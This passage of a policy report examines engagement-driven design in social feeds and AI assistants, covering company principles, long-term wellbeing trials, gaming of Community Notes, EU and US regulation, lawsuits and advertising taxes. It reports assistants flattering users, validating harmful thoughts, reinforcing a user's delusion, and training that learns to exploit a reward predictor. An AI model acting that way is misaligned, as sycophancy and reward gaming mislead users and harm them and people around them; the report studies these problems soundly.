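|---|---|---|
| Engagement | The company has said separately that it does not optimise for time spent | Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, and should not try to increase use |
| Flattery | The assistant should not flatter users or always agree, and its facts should not change with the way a question is put | Claude should not flatter users or be sycophantic |
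| Dependence | The assistant may be warm but should not encourage isolation or excessive emotional dependence | Claude should accept the kinds of reliance a person would endorse on reflection, and care whether they have other support |
| Society | The assistant should have no agenda of its own, and OpenAI rules out uses that manipulate people on a large scale or erode civic participation | Claude should protect people's ability to think for themselves and avoid damaging the institutions that support public debate and self-government |

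Anthropic and OpenAI largely agree about flattery but differ more on dependence. Anthropic's test is roughly whether the person would endorse their reliance on Claude on reflection. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, in which case Claude can simply supply it. Doing so would serve them badly if they had said they wanted to improve their programming. OpenAI's rule concerns isolation and is easier to check, because a conversation usually shows more signs of isolation than of what a person would endorse on reflection.

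The best evidence of compliance concerns flattery, and it is mixed. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seldom gave way to users when told to put accuracy first, but did so far more often without that instruction. The model could therefore behave as OpenAI asks, but did not do so reliably by default. Anthropic reports a lower figure for sycophancy in personal guidance, but that figure comes from ordinary use rather than conversations designed to cause failure, so the two results do not show which company complies better.

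The main evidence on dependence is the study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues. It gives a rate for severe cases but doesn't show whether Claude encouraged the dependence or tried to reduce it. None of these studies tests the clauses about society.

The promises about engagement are the hardest to check because they concern what a company rewards rather than what its assistant writes. An assistant could follow every rule in the table even if its developer had picked it over an equally polite version because it brought more return visits. To rule that out, an outsider would need to see the company's A/B test results and which version it chose.

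### Measuring outcomes over weeks

Written principles reduce developers' reliance on users' ratings, but developers usually still train models by judging one answer at a time. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that this is the deeper fault. They define "alignment myopia" as treating what people prefer in the moment as a guide to what will benefit them and society over time. They want developers to measure how months of use affect people's ability to think and learn, their relationships, their emotional health, and their sense of who they are and what they can do.

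They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who worked with AI. At first the specialists became more productive, but their expertise gradually eroded because they no longer got the practice they needed. Rating single answers could not have revealed this decline, since each answer may have been excellent.

Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, also warn against using retention as the main measure of "long-term value", as many social media companies did after realising that clicks were a poor guide. Retention can also rise because people use a product out of habit.

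A direct measure would resemble the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, who randomly assigned people to different assistants and asked them about their lives three weeks later. A developer needs roughly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the fall in satisfaction with real-life company in that trial. For the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.03, about the size of the effect in the ranking trial, it needs about 17,000 in each group. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could recruit either number.

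Using the results in training is much harder. Suppose someone has a hundred conversations in three weeks and ends up less inclined to confide in friends. The final survey does not show which conversations caused the change, or whether a new job did. Denton and colleagues add that diary studies and repeated surveys are slow and expensive, and that their findings usually arrive after a model has been built. A developer could train a second model to predict the three-week result from a single conversation and use its predictions as a reward. But the assistant would learn to produce whatever the predictor scores highly, even where the predictor is wrong, just as it now learns to score well on a model of people's ratings.

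For now, long trials are probably more useful for deciding whether to release a model than for training it. A company could train its assistant as it does today, give two candidate versions to volunteers for a month, and refuse to release the one that left people lonelier or less willing to settle a quarrel. The check would need more authority than OpenAI's expert testers had in April 2025. It would also delay each release by a month, which is a disadvantage when rivals release models every few weeks.

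Denton and colleagues report no experiment, and much of the research they draw on is short, correlational or about products sold as companions. Alongside possible harms, they list benefits over the same period, including less loneliness for some users and more confidence before a difficult conversation. Measuring an assistant's effects over a month might therefore show that critics were wrong to distrust it.

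### When people learn to game the new measure

Every measure in this section is itself a proxy that people will learn to exploit. Community Notes, for example, guards against mobs by requiring approval from people with different viewpoints, but it infers those viewpoints from past ratings, which people can fake. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), several of whom work on Community Notes, found in *Gaming Consensus* that in X's historical data, fewer than ten coordinated ratings could have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the approval threshold. The estimate covers only the central formula, without the other protections X had in place, and X has since added defences against this kind of manipulation.

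Reducing one weakness can worsen another. Under Laprevotte's faster rule, a single established account could block 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4% under X's system. But five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0%.

A company can also meet a target for social health without any outsider's help. In the ranking trial, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed partly because they felt cooler towards their own. A platform paid to reduce that gap could do so by making users equally hostile to all politicians. It could also remove politics from the feed, which might calm people but leave them less informed. Even a genuine reduction in hostility may not bring the benefits it is meant to indicate, since Voelkel and colleagues made people feel warmer towards their opponents without making them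 more democratic.

Engagement is open to the same abuse and is further from what matters, so the objection does not make it the better target. The objection is a reason not to optimise any single measure very hard. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a feed, people gained while the company pursued its incomplete objective moderately, but lost when it pursued the last few per cent. Adding a small weight on bridging to an existing ranker is less likely to backfire than building a feed to maximise bridging. It also helps to keep some measures, such as an independent survey of hostility, out of the ranker. If hostility falls on the measure the company rewards but not in the survey, something has gone wrong.

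### Who decides what counts as healthy

Designers of a ranker that reduces hostility have to define hostility. In the ranking trial, the most promising of the five rankers moved posts down for "moral outrage" and "alienation". Much of what it buried was presumably abuse, but people are also outraged when they learn that the police have killed an unarmed man, and most of the movements that later generations admire were outraged too. When selecting posts to insert, Challenging Stereotypes screened out those with excessive pessimism or strongly partisan framing, which would exclude a good deal of honest reporting when the year's news is bad.

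*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* describes its goal as making conflict constructive rather than eliminating it, and its participants agreed to take part in an experiment. A company that made the same ranking choices for everyone would have no such consent. It could decide a few weeks before an election that criticism of the government was destabilising and rank it lower, and each user would see only a slightly calmer feed. Even a well-meaning company would have this power, and a government that wanted less criticism could put pressure on the company to use it.

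With bridging, the company still decides which divisions count, even though users decide what deserves to be seen. X's system places everyone on a single line. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X does this "to avoid overfitting", meaning that a more detailed model might treat chance patterns in the ratings as real differences of opinion. The line is whatever best explains past ratings. An expert who advised the Oversight Board pointed out that in some countries it might separate fans of a football star from everyone else and miss the political divide entirely.

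The consequences are worst for minorities. Where the main parties disagree about taxes but share a prejudice against a small ethnic group, a false note about that group could win approval from both sides. The Oversight Board therefore advised Meta to be extremely cautious in countries whose conflicts do not fit on one axis, and to keep notes out of countries in crisis. Meta accepted part of this advice in June 2026 and said it would weigh the board's criteria (*Community Notes PAO*). In September it began tests in sixteen Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, according to *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026).

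Requiring agreement also gives each large camp something close to a veto over accurate statements. One study that the board cites looked at misleading posts on X for which somebody had proposed an accurate note, and found that users never saw the note in 74% of cases. If one party's supporters reject a true statement about an election, a bridging system will treat the statement as partisan. The best defence for someone lying about the election is therefore to persuade enough people that the true statement favours the other side.

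Tuning an assistant for harmony has a similar effect in private conversations. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had AI judges favour values such as supportiveness and social harmony, the model they trained became more likely to agree when it shouldn't. Denton and colleagues accept that ideas of well-being differ between cultures, and that a person's preferences may conflict with what others think is good for them. They ask developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values. This would make the disagreement clearer, though it would not settle it.

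Every order of posts favours somebody, so companies cannot avoid choosing. In the trial by Gauthier and colleagues, X's ordinary ranker moved some people's political opinions in a conservative direction, though nobody had announced that as a goal. Companies can make their choices easier to see and contest. X publishes the code and ratings behind Community Notes, so outsiders could measure the delays and find the weaknesses. Meta had told the Oversight Board that it planned to release similar data, but when the board issued its opinion in March 2026, Meta had supplied only summary figures, in confidence.

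## Laws, lawsuits and taxes

Companies will usually drop a calmer feed or a blunter assistant that earns them less, unless the law changes what they must do or how much of their earnings they can keep. In 2026 regulators in Brussels and jurors in Los Angeles found fault with products built to hold attention. But most of the new rules and lawsuits deal with harm to users, particularly children, and very few deal with harm to anyone else.

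### Systemic risk under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Articles 34 and 35 require these companies to assess the "systemic risks" that arise from their design and algorithms, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. These risks include harm to children, mental well-being, civic discourse and elections. Few laws deal so directly with the harm a product does to people other than its users. If a platform's ranking algorithm made citizens hate one another, the company would have to act even if every user enjoyed the feed.

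The European Commission enforces these duties. It has opened cases about elections, including one about TikTok in December 2024, after Romania annulled the first round of a presidential election. But its main findings on feed design in 2026 all concern users' well-being.

| Date | Product | What the Commission objected to | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations | Features such as infinite scroll disabled over time, effective screen breaks, a changed recommender |
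| July | Facebook and Instagram | The same features | Autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, real breaks, a less engagement-driven recommender |
| November | TikTok's "For You" feed | Long runs of videos about sadness, isolation or body image | Recommendations based on what users say they want, rather than on how long they watch |

In the February case, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also found that the app's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026).

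The November case goes further because it challenges the ranking itself. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials knew of no earlier enforcement action like it anywhere. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos, concentrating on ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. A video about what somebody eats in a day may be harmless on its own but harmful when hundreds like it appear in a row. The Commission also found that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while, so the ranker was apparently giving more weight to what people watched than to what they asked for.

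The Commission's remedy targets the measurement gap. It could help a teenager who keeps watching videos about dieting but wishes the videos would stop. It would probably do less about attacks on political opponents, which stayed about as common in Milli and colleagues' simulation of such a feed.

None of these findings is final or has yet forced a company to change its product. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026) and the November ones "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

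The companies' best argument may be legal rather than scientific. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) points out that the DSA does not define addictive design or mention infinite scroll, autoplay or engagement optimisation. A public authority may punish a company only if the rule was clear enough for the company to know what it required. The Commission could have published guidelines on addictive design first, as it did on protecting children, but it went straight to enforcement. In its case against X, about seventeen months passed between the preliminary findings and the fine. At that pace, binding decisions against Meta and TikTok would come in 2027 or later, and appeals would add years. The threat of such decisions may still lead the companies to negotiate a redesign sooner.

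Verfassungsblog supports action on compulsive use but objects that a narrow focus on addiction leaves out other harms, including the distortion of politics. More precise rules might not fix this omission. A rule that autoplay must be off by default is easy to write and check, but nobody has written an equally clear rule limiting how much a feed may add to political hostility.

### A feed without profiling

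Other parts of the DSA give users more control. Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate people. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy a blue tick that users might take as proof of identity. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each feed that does not rely on profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict what someone will like. A feed that shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first, would normally qualify.

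A Dutch case provides the clearest evidence that one of these rules changed a product. Facebook and Instagram already offered feeds without profiling, but these feeds were hard to find, and the apps switched back to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened them or moved to another section. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta shortly before the Dutch election of October 2025. The Amsterdam court ordered Meta to remember each user's choice and make the option easy to reach (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). The judges thought that having to choose repeatedly caused "choice fatigue", and that freedom to choose a feed mattered to a democratic election.

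Meta argued that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It introduced them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling and well after the election. About 4% of users still did not have them in mid-March. An appeal court upheld the order in March and doubled the maximum penalty for non-compliance to €10 million. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. If it wins, Dutch users may get back the old design, which users in the rest of the EU still have.

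The ruling lets people act on a considered preference that Meta's apps had kept overriding. Its effect on society depends on how many people use this option, and Fabbri ends by asking whether they will. Even heavy use might not reduce hostility, since Guess and colleagues detected no reduction from a newest-first feed on Facebook.

### Which assistants the European rules cover

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties that this brings, including assessing risks to elections and users' well-being, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

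The designation rests on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function. But when a man asks ChatGPT who was right in a quarrel with his sister, it can answer without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, consider it an open question whether the DSA's duties extend to such chats. They see a case for counting the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI would then have to include in its risk assessment. If it isn't counted, the DSA may cover how ChatGPT picks its news sources but hardly apply to how it flatters people.

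Access to data may be more useful than the risk assessments, which companies write about themselves. Approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and judge whether the company's countermeasures work. OpenAI will also have to publish a record of the advertisements it shows. Researchers may also be able to obtain the results of its A/B tests, depending on how broadly regulators interpret the right to data.

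The EU's AI Act covers assistants of every size. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The harm can fall on the user, on a group or on "another person", so in principle the ban covers harm to people who don't use the system.

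Suppose an assistant flatters Nadia into cutting off her friend Clare. The company may have broken the ban even if it only wanted satisfied customers, because the ban covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that aim. In its guidelines on the ban, the Commission recognises that a system can learn manipulative techniques through training on human feedback. But Clare would still have to show that the answer was manipulative and not just bad advice, that Nadia would otherwise have kept the friendship, and that losing one friend is a significant harm. Each nudge could fall short of the threshold even if millions of them together did real damage. The ban suits extreme cases, and there is little sign that it has made ordinary assistants less agreeable.

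### Rules for children and companion chatbots

In September 2026 the Commission proposed a more specific law, the KIDS Act. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, explains that the act would ban social media and video platforms from using designs likely to encourage compulsive use by minors, such as endless feeds without meaningful breaks and rewards that users lose if they stay away. According to Martin, platforms could no longer rely solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*, adds that AI companions would be off by default for minors, and that platforms would have to show their services are safe instead of waiting for regulators to prove otherwise.

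Clear rules like these would answer much of the complaint that the DSA is too vague. They could also affect adults, because the design rules would apply to every user unless the provider had established that the person was over 18. An adult who declined an age check would get the child's version. Some adults might welcome that, but others will object to having to identify themselves, or submit to an estimate of their age, to use an ordinary feed. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on the proposal.

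American states have moved faster on chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The definition could include a general assistant that remembers its users, but it excludes bots that only provide customer service. Operators must:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
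- publish and follow a procedure for conversations about suicide, including referral to crisis services;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit material from those minors.

People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York has a similar law, in force since November 2025, that requires reminders every three hours for users of any age. The state's attorney general enforces it.

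These laws are mostly based on the assumption that users need reminding that they are talking to an AI, but labelling a reply as AI did not make it less persuasive in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. The California duties towards minors apply only when the operator knows the user's age, which gives companies a reason not to find out. The procedure for suicidal users may well save lives, but it does not help someone who gradually becomes more convinced that everyone else is at fault.

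An early draft of SB 243 would have targeted engagement directly by barring operators from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them coming back, but legislators removed that clause. Utah's 2025 law does more about the incentive gap, but it covers only mental health chatbots. It bars operators from using what users type to choose which advertisements to show them, so operators gain less from keeping users talking. If a user mentions insomnia, for example, the operator cannot use that to show them mattress advertisements.

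### Suing over the design

A lawsuit can change incentives without new legislation. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for a young user's addiction to social media. The jury determined that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young people without concern for their well-being, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). It awarded $6 million in damages, as Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports. Both companies appealed in July.

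Whether the verdict is upheld matters far more than the size of the award. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $164 billion, so it takes in $6 million roughly every twenty minutes, and one award of that size is too small to matter to the company. But many similar suits are pending, and a thousand such awards would cost $6 billion, so the companies have good reason to fight the first one.

The companies have two main legal defences. Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, which can include a publisher's choice of what to print. Plaintiffs reply that they are suing over the product's design, not over any post.

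Judges have disagreed about which features count as product design and which count as publishing. In 2023 the state judge overseeing the Los Angeles cases let the negligence claim over design features go ahead. A federal judge in Oakland, overseeing a parallel group of cases, allowed claims about weak parental controls and age checks but held that Section 230 blocked claims about algorithms that promote addictive use, the part of the product most responsible for the measurement gap.

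The two defences also conflict, because the more a company presents its feed as its own speech, the harder it is to argue that the feed is somebody else's content. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia used this reasoning in 2024, when it held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "challenge" to a ten-year-old girl who died attempting it. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, also in 2024, the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts as expression when the platform applies its own standards about content. The Court expressly left open whether this also covers feeds that respond only to how users behave. A company that says its ranker just gives people what they click on may therefore weaken its free-speech defence.

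That uncertainty has left some room for legislation. In September 2025 another appeals court refused to block most of a California law that requires platforms to get a parent's consent before giving children feeds personalised using their past behaviour.

Section 230 probably gives less protection to companies that make assistants, because assistants write their own answers. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of Character.AI's chatbots, took his own life. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court made no final ruling on that question.

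The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that the company designed GPT-4o to foster dependence and hurried its safety testing, and that ChatGPT validated their son's most harmful thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT directed him to sources of help many times.

Both companies changed their products while these claims were pending. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and in November Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The timing suggests that the lawsuits had some effect, but California was passing SB 243 in the same months and the companies were getting very bad publicity, so no one can say how much each contributed. TikTok has also reached a settlement with Alabama, but EU officials told reporters that it "does not go as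 deep" into the recommender as their own case, according to Martin.

Developers can be sued over harm to people who never used their products. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The suit alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the son's delusion that his mother was plotting against him. If courts accept such claims, developers will have to pay for some of the harm their products do to non-users.

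Lawsuits would address only harm that leaves an identifiable victim, because a plaintiff has to show an injury and connect it to the defendant's conduct. No citizen could prove a personal loss from a shift in political hostility as small as the one in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. The sister who never received an apology could not prove a loss either. Fear of being sued might also lead a developer to make its assistant refuse to discuss anything painful, which would leave some lonely people with nobody to talk to.

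### Why political harm mostly escapes

Legislators have practical reasons to begin with children and compulsive use. Almost everyone accepts that adults may protect children from some of their own choices, so the objection that such laws are paternalistic is weaker for children. And a ban on autoplay applies to all videos regardless of their content.

A rule against divisive feeds would require an official to decide which posts were divisive, and American courts would almost certainly strike it down. The EU's Digital Services Act avoids part of this problem by letting each platform assess its own effects on civic discourse. But that also leaves courts little to enforce, and a platform can comply by writing a long report and making a modest change.

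Regulators could require evidence about a feed's effects without prescribing what those effects must be. For instance, they could make the largest platforms run long trials of their rankers, publish the effects on hostility and trust, and let independent researchers choose the questions. The DSA's rules on data access are a step towards this, but these rules still let a company keep a more profitable feed after its effects become public.

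### Taxing advertising

Lawmakers can tax digital advertising without deciding which speech is harmful. In a 2019 article in the *New York Times*, the economist Paul Romer proposed a tax on revenue from targeted digital advertising, with higher rates for larger companies. A company could avoid the tax by charging its users instead of selling targeted advertising. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have since proposed a flat 50% tax on digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. They too hope to push companies towards business models that depend less on capturing attention and data.

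Unlike a charge on each hour of use, a tax on advertising revenue does not directly penalise the most engaging feed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a social network can earn $10 a month per user from advertising with its most engaging feed, $9 with a calmer one, or $6 from subscriptions without advertising. The network pays the same rate on advertising revenue from either feed.

| What the company keeps per user | No tax | 10% tax | 50% tax |
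|---|---|---|---|
| Most engaging feed, with advertising | $10 | $9 | $5 |
| Calmer feed, with advertising | $9 | $8.10 | $4.50 |
| Subscriptions | $6 | $6 | $6 |

The tax takes the same share from both feeds, so the calmer feed with advertising is never the most profitable option. A 10% tax raises money but doesn't change the product. Only a rate above 40% makes the company switch to subscriptions, which might give it less reason to prolong sessions. This supports Acemoglu and Johnson's high rate over a low one.

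In 2021 Maryland became the first American state to tax digital advertising, at rates from 2.5% to 10% depending on a company's worldwide revenue, with an exemption for news organisations. A county judge struck the tax down in 2022, but Maryland's highest court set that ruling aside in 2023 because the companies challenging the tax had not first gone through the state's procedure for tax disputes. The companies sought refunds in the Maryland Tax Court, arguing among other things that the tax breaks a federal law against discriminatory taxes on internet commerce.

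In August 2025, a federal appeals court held that Maryland had violated companies' freedom of speech by forbidding them to add its digital advertising tax to customers' bills as a separate line. The ruling left the tax in place but makes it easier for companies to pass the cost on openly, as Google does with surcharges on advertisers in Britain and other countries that tax digital services. If advertisers bear most of the cost, platforms have even less reason to change their feeds, and no one has shown that Maryland's tax has led any of them to do so.

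A tax high enough to change the business model would also leave many people without a service they now use for free, because they would not pay $6 a month for it. The tax would do little to change how assistants behave, since advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue and flattery can bring in subscription revenue too.
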